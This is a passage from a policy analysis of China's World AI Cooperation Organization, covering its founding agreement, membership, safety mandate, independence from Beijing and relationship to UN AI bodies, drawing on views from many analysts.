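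At least two of the 38 signatories had therefore completed their approval by early December. It is unclear how many more must do so before the organization legally exists, because the threshold for entry into force is not available.

Guo did not name a head for the organization or give its address or a date for its first meeting. Guo also did not mention Tokayev's earlier offer to host the first session in Astana, which Aq Zhaiyq reported in *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026) on the day of Tokayev's July speech.

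## Doubts about the organization, and where the two sides differ

### First reactions in 2025

When China proposed the organization in the summer of 2025, it did not explain how it would work, so there was little to object to. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* therefore withheld judgement on the organization's impact, though it said the organization could become a significant part of China's AI diplomacy. It also noted that the ministers who met at the conference had apparently concentrated on closing AI divides, and that the official summary did not emphasize safety. President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal himself that autumn, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* still described the details as "sparse".

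Other commentators reacted mainly to the rivalry with Washington. "The two camps are now being formed," an analyst said in Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025), the day after Premier Li Qiang's speech. Tech Diplomacy Now's newsletter commentary *Dueling Visions for AI* predicted that AI on Beijing's terms would avoid subjects the Party finds sensitive, such as democracy, minority rights and the status of Taiwan. This criticism applies more to Chinese models than to the organization, which had no programme yet.

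Neither the United States nor the EU seems to have responded formally to the proposal, and any statement by Britain, India or Japan attracted little notice. The American position is easy enough to infer. Basu (2026) points out in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Trump administration's AI plan promised to counter "Chinese influence in international governance bodies". Britain preferred to deal with China directly, and the two held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. India hosted its own AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

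These governments may have stayed silent because they disapproved, or because they saw no need to answer a proposal that took up one sentence of the official summary. There is no sign that any of them has signed the agreement since, and a signature by the United States, India or Japan would have been widely reported.

### The fear of dependence

Criticism increased after the signing in July 2026, although most critics had not seen the founding agreement. China had sent it to the governments it invited but had not made it public, which a commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university, criticized that month. The early critics therefore wrote mostly about what China would gain.

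The bluntest of them are Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. In *How the US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, they expect developing countries to become dependent on China step by step. A government might begin with Chinese models and training courses, then add Chinese cloud services and payment systems, and adopt the technical standards that go with them. Each addition makes leaving more expensive, which gives Beijing political leverage. They expect WAICO to provide the accompanying diplomacy.

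Cronin and Lai's main example is Indonesia, one of the founders. Alibaba and JD.com have invested heavily in the country's largest online marketplaces, and Huawei dominates Indonesia's 5G networks, so China could add AI services on top. Because all of this predates WAICO, it shows that dependence on Chinese technology is possible but doesn't show that the organization would make it worse.

The argument also applies more to some products than others. A cloud provider can cut off a customer overnight, but nobody can take back a model a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, even regards open models as a commercial problem for China. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, she argues that no company can charge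 a lasting premium for model weights that anyone can use.

Dependence on American suppliers has risks too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed expert discussion on 23 July that covered Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Many of the initiative's signatories wanted reassurance about access to the best US models, because Washington had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner. Countries that can't build their own models may in practice have to choose whom to depend on.

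Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes a more measured case in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum for specialists. She describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way to move the Global South onto China's "AI stack" (its chips, cloud services, models and applications). She thinks China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organizations have not been particularly successful, but she finds this offer more attractive than most because many governments can't afford frontier American models and distrust institutions they had no part in building.

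Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions gradually change what people accept as good practice by convening governments, training officials and setting technical standards. He worries that WAICO could spread China's state-centred approach this way without replacing any existing forum. This is more plausible than the "tech trap" because it requires no coercion, only the courses and meetings that WAICO plans to hold. It is also much harder to test. If Kenya, for example, tightened its control of online speech in 2030, it would be difficult to tell whether a WAICO seminar in Shanghai had contributed.

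### Reach

WAICO had 29 founders in July 2026 and 38 by November. More than 170 countries attended the UN's two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in early July, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, a report from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). But attending committed them to almost nothing, while WAICO members will owe annual contributions. Pax Silica is a closer comparison. It had 24 signatories after its June summit, and its declaration is not binding.

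Doubters care more about who the founders are. The experts summarised by Tanner and colleagues said there were few high-level signatories and "no Western and few African participants", and they called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They were wrong about Africa, since ten of the 29 founders are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law who has analysed the agreement, names South Africa and Kenya among them.

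They were right about the West. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays for the Asia Society, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues also find no major Western democracy on the list. Schaefer wrote that she would not believe the effort was gaining traction until a broader range of countries signed. Eight more countries signed within two weeks, including Vietnam and Dominica, which made the membership more varied but added no leading AI power.

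Magliveras expects that the EU will never be interested in WAICO, because it already has binding rules in its AI Act. Politics is probably at least as important a reason. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and Caster thinks Serbia's decision to co-found WAICO with Belarus and Russia should be a "wake-up call" for Europe.

China's answer is that the organization is open to any state. Article 10 of the agreement allows any state to apply and sets no criteria, though the organization's Council has to approve each application. The founders also don't behave much like a bloc. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Basu had argued in May that developing countries had not endorsed China's new institutions. The signing made that claim out of date, but he also wrote that these countries want to work with several powers at once, as Kazakhstan is doing.

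Most rich countries are absent from WAICO. It can run training courses without them, but for work on the most powerful AI models, the absence of the United States matters most. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent, so even if they all joined, WAICO could not settle much about these models without the United States.

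The United States and China have a separate channel for that, a bilateral dialogue on AI that they launched in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A month later, The Next Web (2026) reported that the two countries had said they would work together on guardrails but had given few details. In July, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described the dialogue in DigiChina as "still taking shape" and suggested that safety might be one of the few areas where their interests begin to overlap. The topic remained on the agenda after Xi and President Donald Trump met in the autumn.

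WAICO may begin work with very few members. Only three countries have to ratify the agreement for it to enter into force, according to Magliveras, and China was the first to do so. He thinks that the low threshold should get the organization started early, but that its future will be in doubt if other countries are slow to ratify it.

### Severe risks or capacity building

WAICO has a formal mandate on safety. Article 2 of its agreement, as Magliveras summarises it, includes collectively addressing AI's risks among the organization's purposes. But none of the functions in Article 3 is specifically about safety. They include capacity building, matching supply with demand and support for the UN, all of which Xinhua reported, as well as aligning governance rules and technical standards, which Xinhua did not list. Article 3 also confines WAICO to civilian AI, so it has no role in autonomous weapons.

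If WAICO improves AI safety, it will most likely do so through its work on standards. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones, and she thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. Members that rely on Chinese models would clearly benefit from such testing, but China may not want an organization in Shanghai to publish bad results for Chinese companies.

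Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the section on WAICO in the Asia Society essays, calls it an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative". Contacts close to China's regulators told him that in practice "safety" means security and control of information. Graylin therefore expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. He found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but his contacts seem to have had the UN in mind as a partner, not WAICO.

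Analysts disagree about how seriously China's leaders take these risks. Xi's July 2026 keynote contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who also wrote for DigiChina. Paul Triolo, another of the Asia Society essayists, called the safety remarks "groundbreaking".

Arcesati is more careful about what Xi meant. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech treated human control broadly, as covering human judgement and power in general. Arcesati sees a hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves, because Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. But she finds it unclear whether the leadership worries about alignment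 the way safety researchers do.

Lu considers the same phrase more significant. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or include it in a list, but Xi featured it prominently and had also discussed it at length at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models having caught up. While they lagged, Beijing could treat the dangers of frontier models as distant, but a country that wants to lead has to engage with what others fear. She calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic.

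Arcesati and Lu could both be right, because Arcesati asks what Xi believes and Lu asks what Xi has reason to say. Both doubt that his words alone prove much, and Lu points out that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Some later evidence favours Arcesati's view. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks from AI, which suggests that officials below Xi were taking up the subject.

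Even if the leadership is sincerely worried about AI's dangers, it might not use WAICO to address them, and Xi did not give WAICO that job. Supporters can reasonably defend that choice. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what to prioritise. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. WAICO is an organization of governments doing what governments asked for, which makes its priorities legitimate but does nothing about the dangers that worry the other groups.

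### Independence from China

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, and the agreement somewhat supports this. The member states sit on the Council, which makes the decisions and elects its chairperson with regard to geographical balance. If the Council can't reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Magliveras describes no Chinese veto, so on paper the other members could outvote China.

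WAICO stands out because its host is also its sponsor and by far the strongest AI power among its members. Magliveras calls it a project that one state devised and has so far carried out alone. A small member that wants computing power or training will hesitate to vote against the country most likely to provide them. The seat in Shanghai is not damning by itself, just as a headquarters in New York does not make the UN an arm of the American government.

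Money could add to China's influence. Members pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, but WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort the organization's purposes. A donation from Alibaba or Huawei would be an early test of that rule.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, proposes a harder test, based on Xi's statement in his keynote that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Taiwan is building its own language model from Taiwanese government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to reduce its dependence on models from the mainland. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. The example is a little unfair to WAICO, since Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a nation and would keep it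 out of any intergovernmental body. But it shows that China's political claims limit its respect for other cultures, and members with less sensitive projects may wonder what other limits there are.

The spread of Chinese models also raises this problem in everyday use. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor content on topics such as the right to protest, wherever people use it. Users can retrain an open model to remove the censorship, but a ministry with few engineers probably won't. One of WAICO's functions is to encourage open-source development, and Chinese companies are the obvious suppliers of open models.

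Chinese officials and executives already promote open models together without WAICO. At a UN conference in July 2026, dozens of them pitched open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. One speaker, who runs a government-backed research institute, told Semafor that it was very important for the rest of the world to have a choice. That is a fair point, but an independent WAICO would go further by helping members compare Chinese models with American, European or local ones, including when the Chinese model performed worse.

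China's interest in sharing its models may also be limited. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. By late October, Concordia AI was analysing new controls, but it did not expect them to end the release of open weights. If China ever withholds its best models from other WAICO members, they will find out how much influence their votes give them.

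### Partner or rival of the UN

The UN set up two AI bodies of its own in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It has a three-year term and presented its first report in July 2026. The other is the Global Dialogue, which will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that. The EU supports the Dialogue, and the EU representative said in Geneva that a successful session could lay the foundation for greater international cooperation, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

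China has always said that WAICO would support this work. In 2025, Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that Beijing was presenting it as a "useful supplement" to the UN. The day after the signing, a Chinese reporter asked how the organization relates to the UN's AI bodies. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China was committed to governance under the UN framework and listed UN agreements it supports. Judging by the transcript in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), he did not explain how WAICO and the UN bodies would divide the work.

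The doubters expect China to use WAICO to influence the UN bodies, though few expect it to replace them. Basu thinks China will build agreement among WAICO's members first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Blablová similarly expects a "standing constituency" for China's positions there. Groups of countries routinely coordinate at the UN, so this would not be improper, but it would give China's preferences more weight in Geneva and New York.

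The UN's current efforts cannot produce binding law on AI. Magliveras argues that if WAICO did produce binding rules, the Global Dialogue would have to involve it, and the scientific panel could hardly ignore its work if the UN asked the panel to draft a legal instrument. This scenario seems remote for now, because the panel's co-chairs have declined even to make policy recommendations, for fear of politicising its evidence, and WAICO's sponsors have shown little interest in binding rules.

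The overlap is greatest in capacity building. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. Graylin describes a competitive reading of WAICO's similar agenda, in which China wants to set standards and create dependencies before the UN agrees on anything binding, and a complementary one, in which the two programmes could merge to everyone's benefit. He thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary one about the substance. He advises Western governments to engage, for instance as observers or by helping with evaluation standards, because a boycott would leave the whole field to China.

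Graylin's advice is sensible if WAICO accepts it. A joint programme with the UN fund, with UN staff helping to choose the projects, would suggest that it has. If WAICO instead ran parallel courses for the same officials, the competitive reading would become more plausible.

The two organizations also differ in who has a say. Companies, academics and civil society groups sat alongside governments in Geneva, whereas WAICO has only a Council of member states and a secretariat, though the Council may create further bodies. Caster thinks the Geneva format is the kind of UN process China likes least, and that it prefers the parts of the system where states decide among themselves. He worries that governments will get used to settling AI policy without the people it affects.

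The United States is not doing much for the UN track either. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva to talk about adoption and economic growth, while putting its diplomatic effort into Pax Silica. Several experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would further divide AI governance discussions into two camps. They also agreed that American engagement would make progress more likely in any multilateral forum.
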